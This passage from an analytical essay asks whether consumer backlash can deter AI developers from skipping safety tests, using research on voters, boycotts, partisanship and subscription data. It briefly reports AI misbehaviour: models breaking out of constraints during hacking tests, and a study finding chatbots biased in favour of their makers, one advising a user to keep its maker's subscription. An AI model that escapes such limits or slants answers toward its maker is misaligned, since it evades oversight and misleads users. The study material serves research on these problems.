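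None of this showed that anyone had cut corners. AISI had found bad behavior in a model, but a developer can test a model thoroughly and still miss a flaw, or find the flaw and release the model with safeguards that AISI then switched off. To conclude that Anthropic had cut corners, the public would also need to know what tests it had run before release, what they had shown and how a careful company would have responded. Customers also could not easily find a developer without similar problems. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of models breaking out of their constraints during hacking tests.

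### Asking the chatbot about its maker

A customer who reads a headline like Arghire's may well ask her chatbot what to make of it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether the answer depends on who made the chatbot. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven companies and asked 21 models about them, three from each company, using 25 prompts. Some prompts asked whether the story was accurate, others asked how it reflected on the company or its chief executive, and one asked how the user should change her behavior towards the company. Other AI models, which were not told who had made the chatbot, scored how favorable each answer was.

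The researchers could not measure favoritism by comparing average scores, because some models are more positive about everything and some stories are worse than others. Instead, they estimated how much more favorably a company's models treated stories about that company than expected, given how those models treated stories about other companies and how other models treated the same stories. They expressed the difference as a partiality score, where 0 means no favoritism and 1 means that a company's models are as favorable as possible about their maker and as unfavorable as possible about everyone else.

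| Company | Partiality score |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | no statistically significant partiality |

The four positive scores are very unlikely to be chance. Finke and Casper fixed their method in advance, and when they shuffled the data a million times, they almost never got scores this high. The scores are modest, but a chatbot that praised its maker without restraint would soon lose its users' trust, so a score near 1 should not be expected. The most favorable answers show how the bias could weaken a sanction. After reading a customer's complaint that Anthropic had left a billing problem unresolved for over a month, Claude Opus 4.7 told the user to keep her subscription. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given a story about an OpenAI model that had made up medical applicants' grades, recommended against boycotting the company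 or using its products less.

Finke and Casper chose these examples because they were extreme, and they did not measure whether such answers change what users do. They could not tell whether the companies trained the bias in deliberately, whether it was a side effect of training, or whether the models developed it on their own. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be even-handed and to be careful about harming Anthropic's reputation, and these two instructions could conflict. At all four companies with a significant score, the newest model showed the least partiality. The newest models may be less biased, or they may have detected more often that they were in an experiment.

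A voter can discount what the opposition party says about the mayor because she knows it wants his job. A chatbot's bias is harder to discount because no single answer reveals it, and the researchers needed thousands of answers to detect it. But a user can easily get around it by asking a rival company's chatbot.

### How accurate the news has to be

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues worked out when news coverage alone could make developers choose safety. In their model, each developer decides whether to make its product safe, which costs an extra amount c, and earns g whenever a user adopts the product. Users cannot see which products are safe. They can pay for a source that has probability q of correctly identifying whether each developer's product is safe, or use a free one that guesses.

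Suppose that every user follows the paid source. It recommends a safe developer with probability q, so that developer expects to earn qg − c. It mistakenly recommends an unsafe developer with probability 1 − q, so that developer expects (1 − q)g. Safety therefore pays only if

qg − c > (1 − q)g, or (2q − 1)g > c.

In one of their simulations g is 0.4 and c is 0.2, so developers gain by being safe only if the source is right more than 75% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, the left-hand side is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which is more than c. If it is right 70% of the time, the left-hand side is 0.16, which is less than c. If it is right half the time, 2q − 1 is zero and developers have no incentive to be safe, however small c is and however faithfully users follow the advice, because safe and unsafe developers win the same number of customers.

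False alarms thus weaken the incentive just as missed shortcuts do, but the deterrence rule in the first section left them out. The hypothetical company there faced a 15% chance of a backlash if it skipped the tests, for an expected loss of $30 million. If a careful company would still face a 5% chance of the same backlash because of a mistaken story, skipping the tests adds only 10 percentage points to the risk and $20 million to the expected loss.

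In practice only some users follow the news. If a share f of them follow the accurate source, and the others adopt whatever they like or trust the guesser, the condition becomes f(2q − 1)g > c. With g at 0.4, c at 0.2 and q at 0.9, more than 62.5% of users would have to follow the accurate source. That is a lot to expect, given how few of the Metaketa voters could recall what they had been told. But it depends on safety costing half of what a developer earns. For the hypothetical company, the tests cost only 1.5% of a year's revenue. If we count revenue as its gain, just under 2% of customers would be enough, provided that they followed a source that was right 90% of the time and stayed away for the whole year. In the first section, the company could ignore a 2% loss because a backlash was unlikely and the customers came back after six months.

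Users also have to think the source is worth paying for. In the same simulation, a safe product is worth 0.4 to a user, an unsafe one costs her 0.8, and the accurate source costs 0.05. Her average payoff depends on how many products are safe:

| Share of products that are safe | Refuse all AI | Follow the accurate source | Adopt everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
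| 95% | 0 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

When half the products are safe, the news source is well worth its price. Once about 88% are safe, a user does better to adopt every product without paying for the source. Developers then notice that nobody is checking, unsafe products spread, and users start paying for news again. The simulated market repeats this cycle indefinitely. When fewer than about 30% of products are safe, users do better to refuse AI altogether, so developers can't win customers by being careful. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixtures, with safety somewhat cheaper and news somewhat more expensive, and 38.6% of them ended in this trap. The market could escape when simulated users and developers occasionally tried something new at random.

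The model covers only harm to the user, as when a health chatbot gives her bad advice. It leaves out harm to third parties, which gives her much less reason to buy information. It also assumes that each user listens to one source, and that the source can make honest mistakes but is not biased. The real cases that the researchers cite were unusually easy to report accurately, because a screenshot or a contract was enough to prove them. In 2024 Google's search feature suggested putting glue on pizza, users shared the screenshot, and Google changed the feature. The same year, a Vox journalist obtained documents showing that OpenAI's exit contracts barred departing staff from criticizing it, and OpenAI dropped the clauses. But to report that a company ran too few tests, a journalist needs a source inside the company and an expert to say how many would have been enough.

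Somebody also has to find that kind of reporting worth doing. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) treats commentators as self-interested, like everyone else in its model. A commentator gains reputation b for a correct recommendation and loses w for a wrong one. She can investigate at cost k and be certain of being right, or guess and be wrong with probability p. Investigating is worthwhile only if users act on what she publishes and k < p(b + w). The paper treats p as fixed, but in a real market it would shrink as products became safer. When 95% of products are safe, a reviewer who calls everything safe without checking is wrong one time in twenty, so investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than a twentieth of the reputation at stake, b + w.

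## Party and brand loyalty

Loyal customers may stay with a company even after accurate news of a safety shortcut. Some may doubt or excuse the charge, and so never blame the company much. Others may accept it fully and blame the company as much as anyone does, but stay because they think even less of its rivals. Both groups renew their subscriptions, so they look the same in sales figures. Better evidence might sway customers who doubt the charge, but those who dislike the rivals will leave only if a rival becomes more attractive.

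### Doubting the charge, or disliking the other side

*Turning a Blind Eye* (Anduiza, Muñoz and Gallego Dobón, 2013) found that voters in Spain, where several corruption scandals had recently come to light, excused their own side. In a survey experiment, respondents judged the seriousness of the same hypothetical corruption case, with the politician belonging to their own party, its main rival or an unnamed party. They judged the offence more severely when the politician came from the rival party. The gap was much larger among supporters of the conservative People's Party than among Socialists, and it disappeared among people with medium or high political knowledge, according to *Double Standards in Tolerance towards Corruption* (UABDivulga, 2014), a summary Anduiza wrote for her university.

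Loyalty also affects what people believe about real scandals. In 2009 the British press published the expenses that members of parliament (MPs) had claimed from public funds, many of them hard to defend. *Crime and punishment the British way* (Larcinese and Sircar) found that voters thought MPs from their own party were less involved than other MPs.

People may excuse misconduct out of a much weaker loyalty than party. *In-Group Loyalty and the Punishment of Corruption* reports laboratory experiments in which researchers sorted people into artificial groups and randomly assigned candidates to the same groups. Participants gained nothing by supporting a candidate from their own group, but they still supported corrupt candidates from it. If people will excuse a stranger because a researcher put him in their group, some may also excuse an AI developer whose product they use every day.

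*Why Don't Partisans Sanction Electoral Malpractice?* (Aarslew, 2022) tested the two explanations against each other with about 2,500 adults each in Denmark and Mexico. Respondents imagined that a particular party had won the next election. Some then read that it had "become clear" that the party had bought votes, threatened people with the loss of social benefits or stuffed ballot boxes. Others read only that there had been more television debates than usual. News of cheating cut support for the new government by 37 percentage points in Denmark and 20 in Mexico, and the party's own supporters condemned the cheating about as strongly as its opponents did.

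Aarslew inferred that strong partisans would rather be governed by their own party after it cheats than by honest opponents they strongly dislike. On the scale for support, the cheating government in Denmark scored about 30 points higher with people who strongly liked its party than the clean government scored with people who strongly disliked its party. In Mexico the difference was 38 points. The Danes who strongly liked the cheating party still rated its government's legitimacy lower, at 2.64 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.17 for the clean government among those who strongly disliked its party.

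That preference depended largely on how much people disliked the alternative. When Aarslew made the same comparison with a party that people disliked only moderately, the cheating party's advantage shrank to 17 points in Mexico and 6 in Denmark, where it could be due to chance. Loyalists may therefore defect if they have a tolerable alternative.

The Spanish and British results do not necessarily contradict this. Aarslew's respondents had little room for doubt because they read that the cheating had become clear. Real accusations are seldom so clear, and an accusation that a developer tested too little may be among the easiest to doubt, since nobody has settled how much testing is enough.

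### How much is the other party worth?

Four in five British voters agreed that the MPs involved in the expenses scandal should resign. Yet by early estimates, those who stood again in 2010 lost only about 1.5% of the vote because of the scandal. Part of the explanation may be that the worst offenders had already left, since Larcinese and Sircar found that most removals happened before the election. Eggers (2014) gives another partial explanation in *Partisanship and Electoral Accountability*, finding that corrupt MPs suffered smaller losses in seats where voters cared more about which party won.

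MPs in those seats were also more likely to be implicated in the scandal. The deterrence theory predicts this if MPs knew that their voters had too much at stake to punish them. The evidence is indirect, because high-stakes seats may differ from others in ways that also affect MPs' honesty. Still, few studies come as close to showing that loyalty weakens discipline as well as sanctions.

In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Graham and Svolik measured how many Americans would cross party lines to punish undemocratic conduct. They used a conjoint experiment, a survey method that estimates how much each feature of an option affects people's choices by varying several features at once. In 2018, they asked 1,691 American voters to make 16 choices each between two candidates for a state legislature. They randomly varied the candidates' age, race, profession, party and policies. In some pairs, one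 candidate held an undemocratic position, such as wanting fewer polling stations in areas that supported the other party.

In Graham and Svolik's survey, taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's vote share from 50.0% to 38.3%, a loss of 11.7 percentage points. The loss was 3.5 points when they looked only at the combinations of party and policy typical of real elections. Only about 13.1% of respondents would desert their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position if it meant voting for the other party. Ignorance does not explain this, because the vast majority had correctly rated the same practices as undemocratic in an earlier wave of the survey. Respondents also punished the other party's candidates more readily than their own.

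Their model shows why polarization protects wrongdoers. Suppose that candidates differ on one policy, which each voter gives a weight α, and that she gives a weight δ to democratic conduct. If both candidates behave, voters split at the midpoint between the two platforms. If one of them takes an undemocratic position, the dividing line moves towards him by

δ / (2αD),

where D is the distance between the platforms. With δ = 2, α = 8 and platforms 0.4 apart, the line moves by about 0.31, and he loses everyone in between. With platforms 0.8 apart, it moves by only 0.16. Voters care about democracy exactly as much as before, but punishing him now means accepting a much worse policy.

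A real election produced a similar pattern. The day before Montana's 2017 special election for its only seat in the US House of Representatives, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Most of the state's registered voters were absentee voters, who had already cast their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes in each precinct with those cast on election day. Voters crossed party lines to punish the assault in politically moderate precincts but not in heavily partisan ones.

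A politician could still lose a close race because of a 3.5-point drop, but the hypothetical developer would not change its decision over a 3.5% loss of revenue, since that would take a loss of 20%.

### Do AI companies have partisans?

Customers grow attached to a product as they use it. They may be fond of their chatbot's manner or simply used to it. Political identity is membership of a side, usually one with an opponent. Few people who like Claude loathe Gemini the way a strong Democrat loathes the Republican Party. So if Aarslew is right that loyalists tolerate cheating mainly because they dislike the alternative, brand attachment should protect a company less than party loyalty protects a politician.

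Some customers may still resemble voters in Eggers's high-stakes seats. A person who thinks it matters enormously which company builds the most powerful AI first may forgive a shortcut by the developer she trusts, because punishing it would help one she trusts less. Brand attachment can also lead people to doubt an accusation, and the company's own chatbot may add to that doubt, given the bias that Finke and Casper measured. They propose that OpenAI and Anthropic state in their published guidelines that their models should be impartial about their maker.

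AI companies could gain real partisans if people came to see liking a company as a sign of belonging to one political side. By 2026 there was evidence of this in the annual Axios Harris poll on the reputations of 100 highly visible companies (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened, and John Gerzema, Harris's chief executive, said that every AI firm in the group except Anthropic had shifted to the right.

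When Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract in February 2026 and OpenAI signed one, people calling for a boycott of ChatGPT cited political donations as one reason. They pointed to $25 million that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave to a political committee supporting Donald Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. But OpenAI's leaders have given to both sides. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which some Republicans read a warning that ChatGPT leaned left, which mentioned that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read a warning about right-wing bias instead. The chatbot was less persuasive to people who thought it was politically biased. The same company could therefore look hostile to either party, depending on which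 executive's donations people heard about.

Trump also attacked Anthropic by name, calling it a "Radical Left AI company" shortly before it lost its contract. xAI's partisan image comes mostly from its founder, Elon Musk, who campaigned for Trump in 2024 and then worked in his administration, but its product may add to that image. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of almost 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections. Сизов (2026) reported in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that xAI's Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that the ChatGPT app declines to give one. Most customers will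 therefore never see such an answer, though they may read about it.

AI companies were not yet fully identified with either party. In the Harris poll, Anthropic had a partisan gap of only 1 point and ranked 15th for reputation overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a September poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A few weeks later, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported a small advantage for Democrats, with many people unsure or trusting neither party.

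### What a name does to agreement

Polls taken during the Pentagon dispute show how quickly agreement about AI can split. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults from February 25, which the think tank commissioned. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12.

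| Position | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech companies have a duty to restrict uses of their products, even against the government's wishes | ITIF | 73% | 65% |
| AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | ITIF | 58% | 43% |
| Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach (asked of those aware of the dispute) | ITIF | 57% | 39% |
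| Sides with Anthropic over Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Change Research | 78% | 14% |

The gap between the parties was 8 points on the general principle and 64 points when people chose between a company and a member of Trump's cabinet. Hegseth's name may not explain all of the difference, because Change Research also told people that he thought AI companies had a duty to support national defense without conditions, and some Republicans may have agreed with that position.

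Another poll from the same week makes it less likely that the merits explain the whole split. Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, found that 52% of Republicans thought the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analyzing citizens' personal data. That is close to one of the two limits Anthropic was defending, yet only 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic.

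People are also much less partisan about an official who punishes a company when they don't know which official or company is involved. Myers, Wander and McGrath (2025), in *Electoral costs of political retaliation*, ran a survey experiment with 528 participants in February 2024 and repeated it with another 490 in April. Each participant read a short news report about a governor whose state's largest business had criticized a bill he supported. Participants who supported a party read about a governor from either their own party or the other one. The governor either did nothing, denounced the business, or denounced it and also removed its tax benefits, called for a boycott and proposed a law to block its future opportunities.

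Denouncing the business did not change support for the governor. When he retaliated against it, people's willingness to re-elect him, on a scale from −10 to 10, fell by 2.2 points if he belonged to the other party and by 4.1 points if he belonged to their own. Republicans were no more tolerant than Democrats of retaliation by a governor from their own party. Myers and colleagues had expected people to be more lenient toward their own party's governor, but they found the opposite.

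This is the most encouraging recent evidence that loyalty does not rule out punishment, but the participants did not have to choose between two candidates. Governors from a participant's own party gained almost 7 points on the same scale, more than governors lost by retaliating. On these averages, a participant choosing between a governor from her own party who retaliated and one from the other party who did not would still have picked her own, which matches Aarslew's result.

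The story also involved an unnamed state, a bill on an unspecified subject and a company without a reputation. In the ITIF survey about the real dispute, 54% of Republicans supported using emergency laws to force an AI company to comply, and 29% opposed it. Most Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute then, so the names in the question probably guided many respondents' answers.

### Goya and Bud Light

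Political loyalty can also bring a company customers. In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the Latin American food company Goya, praised Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a buycott, buying more to support the company. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) uses household purchase records to measure the net effect. Posts and news stories about the boycott far outnumbered those about the buycott, but Goya's sales rose by 22% overall and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. The increase vanished within three weeks.

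Goya's core customers were Latino and tended to lean Democratic, yet they did not significantly reduce their purchases. In heavily Democratic counties, a modest boycott effect lasted up to eight weeks, according to SciTechDaily. Political identity drew new customers from Republican areas, but they had no attachment to the product and soon stopped buying it. Attachment or habit kept the core customers buying despite their political reason to stop.

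The boycott's effect also depended on how easily customers could replace a product. Liaukonytė told MPR News that the boycott hurt Goya's beans more than its adobo seasoning, which has fewer comparable substitutes. In MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023), she said that the boycotts she had studied grew and faded within two to three weeks, along with the news coverage.

The Bud Light boycott lasted longer. In April 2023 the beer brand worked with a transgender influencer on a social media post, and conservatives called for a boycott. Sales fell by 28% over the next three months, according to Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024) in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*, published in the Harvard Business Review. The drop was larger in Republican counties, but sales in Democratic counties then fell further. The researchers attributed this to shops and distributors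 giving the beer less shelf space, so Democrats who did not object to Bud Light found it less often and bought less of it.

Several things made the difference. Bud Light drinkers could easily switch to a very similar beer. No buycott made up for the lost sales, and the company had done little to encourage one. Some LGBTQ advocates saw its first response as an attempt to placate the boycotters, Good Morning America reported, so the left was angry too. According to Brauwelt, a brewing trade magazine, the slow and ambiguous response also kept the story in the news. These explanations fit the facts, but two cases are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

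A frontier developer faces some of the same risks. Its customers may have a close substitute, at least for everyday questions. It doesn't depend on shelf space for its own app, but businesses that build products on its models could quietly switch suppliers and never switch back. It would fare better, as Goya did, if customers who liked the product ignored the politics and people who weren't customers rallied to its defense.

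### What a partisan charge does to the sum

Concern about AI initially has support in both parties, and 64% of Americans think it is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). An accusation that a company skipped a test or failed to publish a system card isn't tied to either party, which helps the accuser. Once a president or a large donor takes a side, many people will judge the accusation by who is making it.

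The hypothetical developer stood to lose $200 million in a backlash. If half of the customers who would have left dismissed the charge as a partisan attack and stayed, the loss would fall to $100 million. At a 15% chance of a backlash, the expected loss would fall from $30 million to $15 million. If sympathizers then bought $100 million of new subscriptions, the company would lose nothing. Assuming that half would stay may be too pessimistic about the effect of public disapproval, because independents are customers too. In the Change Research poll, independents sided with Anthropic by 60% to 17%, and all voters did so by 47% to 31%.

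Partisan anger can also be much stronger than ordinary disapproval. If customers deserted the developer as they did Bud Light, cutting its revenue by 28% for half a year, it would lose $2.8 billion. At the same odds, the expected loss would be $420 million, well above the $300 million it saved by skipping the tests. If the boycott lasted only three months, the expected loss would be $210 million, so it would exceed the savings only if the company expected a longer boycott.

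However, customers reacted to Goya over a compliment to a president and to Bud Light over a social media post, not because either company had endangered anyone. A developer that studied these cases would learn to keep its executives out of politics, which requires no additional safety testing.

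## Choosing a whole package, not a safety record

A customer can stay with a company that cut corners on safety without being loyal to it. Suppose she knows that the maker of her chatbot skipped a safety test, and she blames the company for it. She may still renew because the chatbot writes better code than its rivals, costs the same and already holds a year of her files. Her subscription is a bundled choice, a single decision about all these things, so she cannot use it to reward or punish the company for any one of them alone.

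A customer who stays for the whole package, unlike one who stays out of ignorance or loyalty, already knows about the shortcut and has no attachment to the company that a scandal could weaken. She would leave for a better package. Suppose a clean safety record is worth $3 a month to her. If everything else about her chatbot is worth $10 a month more to her than what a rival with a clean record offers, she stays. If the rival improves until that difference is $2, she switches. Bundling therefore protects a company only while customers value its other advantages more than a clean safety record.

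### What voters trade for honesty

In June 2016, 2,275 people in Spain took part in an online conjoint experiment about corrupt mayors. Each saw three pairs of imaginary candidates and rated how likely they would be to vote for each one. The candidates' sex, party, qualifications, economic record and honesty varied at random. Some had a reputation for honesty, while others were accused of awarding contracts in exchange for gifts, either by rival parties or by a judge.

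On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents rated honest candidates 0.49 on average. A corruption accusation by a judge lowered the rating by 0.27, and one by rival parties lowered it by 0.22. Belonging to a different party from the respondent lowered it as much as the judge's accusation did. A poor economic record also lowered it, but by much less than corruption. A strong enough package could therefore outweigh the charge. Respondents gave 0.61 to an accused candidate from their own party with a good economic record and good qualifications, and 0.39 to an honest candidate from another party with a bad record and little education. That comparison uses the weaker accusation and two extreme packages, and real rivals are usually more alike.

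A voter may count the corruption in full and still choose the candidate because the rest of the package outweighs it, or the rest of the package may make the corruption seem less serious. The second happened to some extent among the Spanish respondents, who penalized a candidate less for an accusation if he came from their own party or had run the economy well. Survey experiments in Sweden and Moldova found a similar effect only in Moldova. Swedes turned against a corrupt mayor whatever the state of the economy, while Moldovans, who live with far more corruption, did so only when the economy was also doing badly.

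If AI companies' customers simply weigh safety against coding ability, a campaigner can persuade them to give safety more weight. But if a very good product makes its maker's safety shortcuts look harmless, that argument will work worst against the company with the best model.

### When voters give up on everyone

Voters can also respond to a bad set of packages by not voting. Chong, De La O and colleagues (2015), in *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?*, studied this in 12 Mexican municipalities whose accounts federal auditors had examined. About a week before the 2009 local elections, leafleters visited households in 450 randomly chosen precincts. In a third of these precincts, the flyer gave the share of an infrastructure fund that the mayor had spent corruptly. In the rest, it gave neutral facts about spending from the same audits. The law barred parties from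 campaigning by then, so they could not reply.

Compared with the neutral flyers, the corruption flyers lowered turnout by 1.3 percentage points, from 52%. The incumbent party lost votes equal to 0.43% of registered voters, but its challengers together lost 0.86%. In the precincts that later received neutral flyers, the incumbent party had won the votes of about 25.1% of registered voters in 2006, and its challengers had won 32.5%. Starting from those results, these losses would slightly raise the incumbent party's share of the votes cast, from 43.6% to 43.9%.

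The flyers had their largest effect where the mayor had misspent more than two-thirds of the money. Turnout there fell by 7 points, the incumbent party lost 2.6 points and the challengers lost 4.5. But only two of the 12 municipalities had audits that bad, and the flyers had no detectable effect where the share of corrupt spending was moderate. This is therefore weak evidence that worse news drives more voters away.

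Chong and colleagues suggest that voters who learn of serious corruption may conclude that no politician can resist it, and so see little point in choosing between them. They support this with their finding of larger effects where the challengers were members of the local congress, one of the most discredited jobs in Mexican politics. In the later Mexican leaflet trial, the incumbent party gained votes, but voters who learned about one party again changed their minds about another.

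A scandal at one AI company could likewise put customers off all of them. The company at fault would still lose money, but its careful rivals would gain nothing and might lose customers too, so the scandal would do little to move money and influence towards safer developers.

### How freely AI customers move

Unlike a voter, an AI customer can choose several products at once and use them for different tasks. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and weighted their answers to match the age and education of AI users nationally. Zou, who works at the firm Profound, defined a person's main assistant as the one they used for most of their tasks. The last two columns of the table below give shares of each assistant's own users.

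| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Pay for it themselves | Employer or school pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 25% | 7% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 12% | 6% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 23% | 11% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| Grok | 20% | 2% | 18% | 3% |

Four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. The split is clearest in coding, where Claude was the main tool for a third of those who used AI. Enthusiasts spread their work across more assistants. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found that 82% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 53% had used at least three. They recruited mostly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, so their respondents are keener on AI than most customers.

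Customers can partly avoid choosing a whole package by splitting their tasks between developers. A programmer who disapproves of a developer can keep using its model for code and take her letters, recipes and medical questions elsewhere. But if she still pays a flat $20 a month, the developer loses very little, and it saves computing power by answering fewer of her questions. To reduce the developer's revenue, she has to cancel, move to a cheaper plan or already be paying by use.

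People also don't always use the assistant they trust more. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59%, or about 350, put Claude higher. Only about 140 people in the whole survey used Claude as their main assistant, so at least 200 trusted Claude more than ChatGPT but mainly used something else. Some of them may have trusted a third assistant more than either. Others probably did what the Spanish respondents did and chose a package they preferred over the most trusted name. Most people also probably took trustworthiness to mean care with their data, and few were probably thinking about biological weapons.

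Zou found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but did not use it. The same gap for ChatGPT was 24 points. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to choose it, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. If use builds trust, a developer's reputation for care mostly reaches its existing customers, which limits how many it can win from rivals.

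### What card payments reveal

People's payments are better evidence than their answers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses credit and debit card records of 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, nearly all of them on plans costing $30 or less a month. Depending on the company, only 20% to 45% of subscribers were still paying a year later, a lower share than for many other subscriptions. The researchers estimate that consumers care much less about which company they use than about having AI at all, and that they see the services as increasingly close substitutes.

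The data came from the payments company Fiserv, and one of the four researchers is a paid consultant to it. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that he says Fiserv did not direct the study. The 2.9% figure covers 82 million people who made at least 20 card transactions in a month, and it leaves out free users and business accounts. The card records also seem inconsistent with Zou's survey. If a quarter of ChatGPT's users paid for it themselves, as her respondents reported, and 2.4% of consumers paid OpenAI, as the card records indicate, only about one American in ten would be using ChatGPT. A Pew survey that Zou cites found that 34% of adults had already used it by 2025. Either her online panel contains too many paying users, or the card records miss many payments, or both.

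These figures give more reason than the studies of voters to think that public disapproval can discipline developers. When products are close substitutes, most customers are like the woman whose chatbot is worth only $2 a month more to her than its rival, so a mild preference for safety is enough to make them switch. A company that loses more than half its subscribers every year also has to keep winning new ones, and people choosing for the first time have no files or habits to give up.

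But high turnover also makes each lost customer worth less. If subscribers leave at a steady rate, one at the company with 45% retention will stay about 15 more months on average, and one at the company with 20% retention will stay seven or eight. In the first section, the hypothetical developer broke even on skipping its tests if 2% of its customers stayed away for five years, but most of those customers would have left long before then anyway. At 45% retention, losing them costs the company about $500 million in revenue, compared with $2 billion if they would all have stayed the full five years. At a 15% chance of a backlash, the expected loss is $75 million, a quarter of what the company saves. This estimate is somewhat too low, because long-standing subscribers usually leave more slowly than new ones, and some of those who lapse would have come back.

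What customers leave for matters even more. Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major model releases. Customers who switch to get the newest model reward whoever releases first, and a developer can release sooner by skipping tests. Suppose the hypothetical developer skips its tests, releases earlier, and attracts customers worth 3% of revenue for half a year. That adds $300 million, so the shortcut is now worth $600 million. To deter it at the same odds, customers worth 40% of revenue would have to leave for half a year, twice as many as before. The 3% is invented, but any gain from an early release increases the loss of customers needed to deter the shortcut.

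Card records cannot show why customers left. PYMNTS, a payments news site, surveyed people who had cut back on AI in their personal lives. Of these, 42% said they preferred to do the tasks themselves, 33% said the tools were less useful than they had expected, 23% said the results were poor, and 19% cited privacy or security concerns. Privacy and security concerns are about the customer's own safety, and some people leave because they find the safeguards too strict.

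Some subscribers also stay without deciding to. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) compared ordinary months at ten subscription services with months in which a customer's bank had replaced her card, so that she had to renew actively. Cancellations were much higher in the replacement months, which implies that many people had been paying for something they no longer valued. If public anger lasts only two weeks, few subscribers will have to decide whether to renew during that time. But AI subscribers leave faster than most, so inertia probably protects AI companies less than it protects other sellers of subscriptions.

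### Paying for better conduct

Some customers say they would pay for better company behavior if it came as a feature of their own plan. In Zou's survey, each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical AI plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied in price, whether people reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Because price and the three practices varied independently, Zou could estimate how large a price difference would offset the effect of each practice on respondents' choices.

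| Practice avoided | Value per month |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers reading conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 |

Respondents valued avoiding human reviewers at $15.24 when the task was highly sensitive and $9.45 when it was not. These are large sums next to a $20 subscription, but respondents did not actually pay them. Over 80% were concerned about the use of their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Ignorance explains part of the gap, since about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who knew had taken more steps to protect themselves, such as deleting their history, and knowledge predicted such steps better than concern did.

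Safety testing was not among the practices, and a developer would find it harder to sell. A company can charge one customer for a plan without human reviewers, but it cannot test a model for her alone, because everyone who uses the model benefits from the test, including people who pay nothing. A customer's willingness to pay for privacy is therefore a poor guide to what she would pay for safety. Privacy can also conflict with safety. Human review is one way for a company to catch people misusing its model, so a customer who pays to avoid it may be paying for weaker oversight.

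### Buyers who did not choose

Individual subscribers provide only part of the industry's income. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions made up about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026 and consumer sales about 20% of Anthropic's. If the hypothetical developer had OpenAI's mix of income, a third of its consumer subscribers would have to leave for it to reach its 20% threshold, and if it had Anthropic's, all of them would.

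The rest of the money comes mainly from organizations, whose employees often have no say in the choice. Microsoft's Copilot is the extreme case in Zou's survey, where an employer or school provided 72% of its paid plans. An employee who disapproves of the developer behind her office assistant cannot cancel a plan she does not buy, but she can use it less or complain to the people who chose it. She may not know which developer's model she is using. Copilot has long relied on OpenAI's models, so a person who has given up ChatGPT in protest may still use an OpenAI model at work every day.

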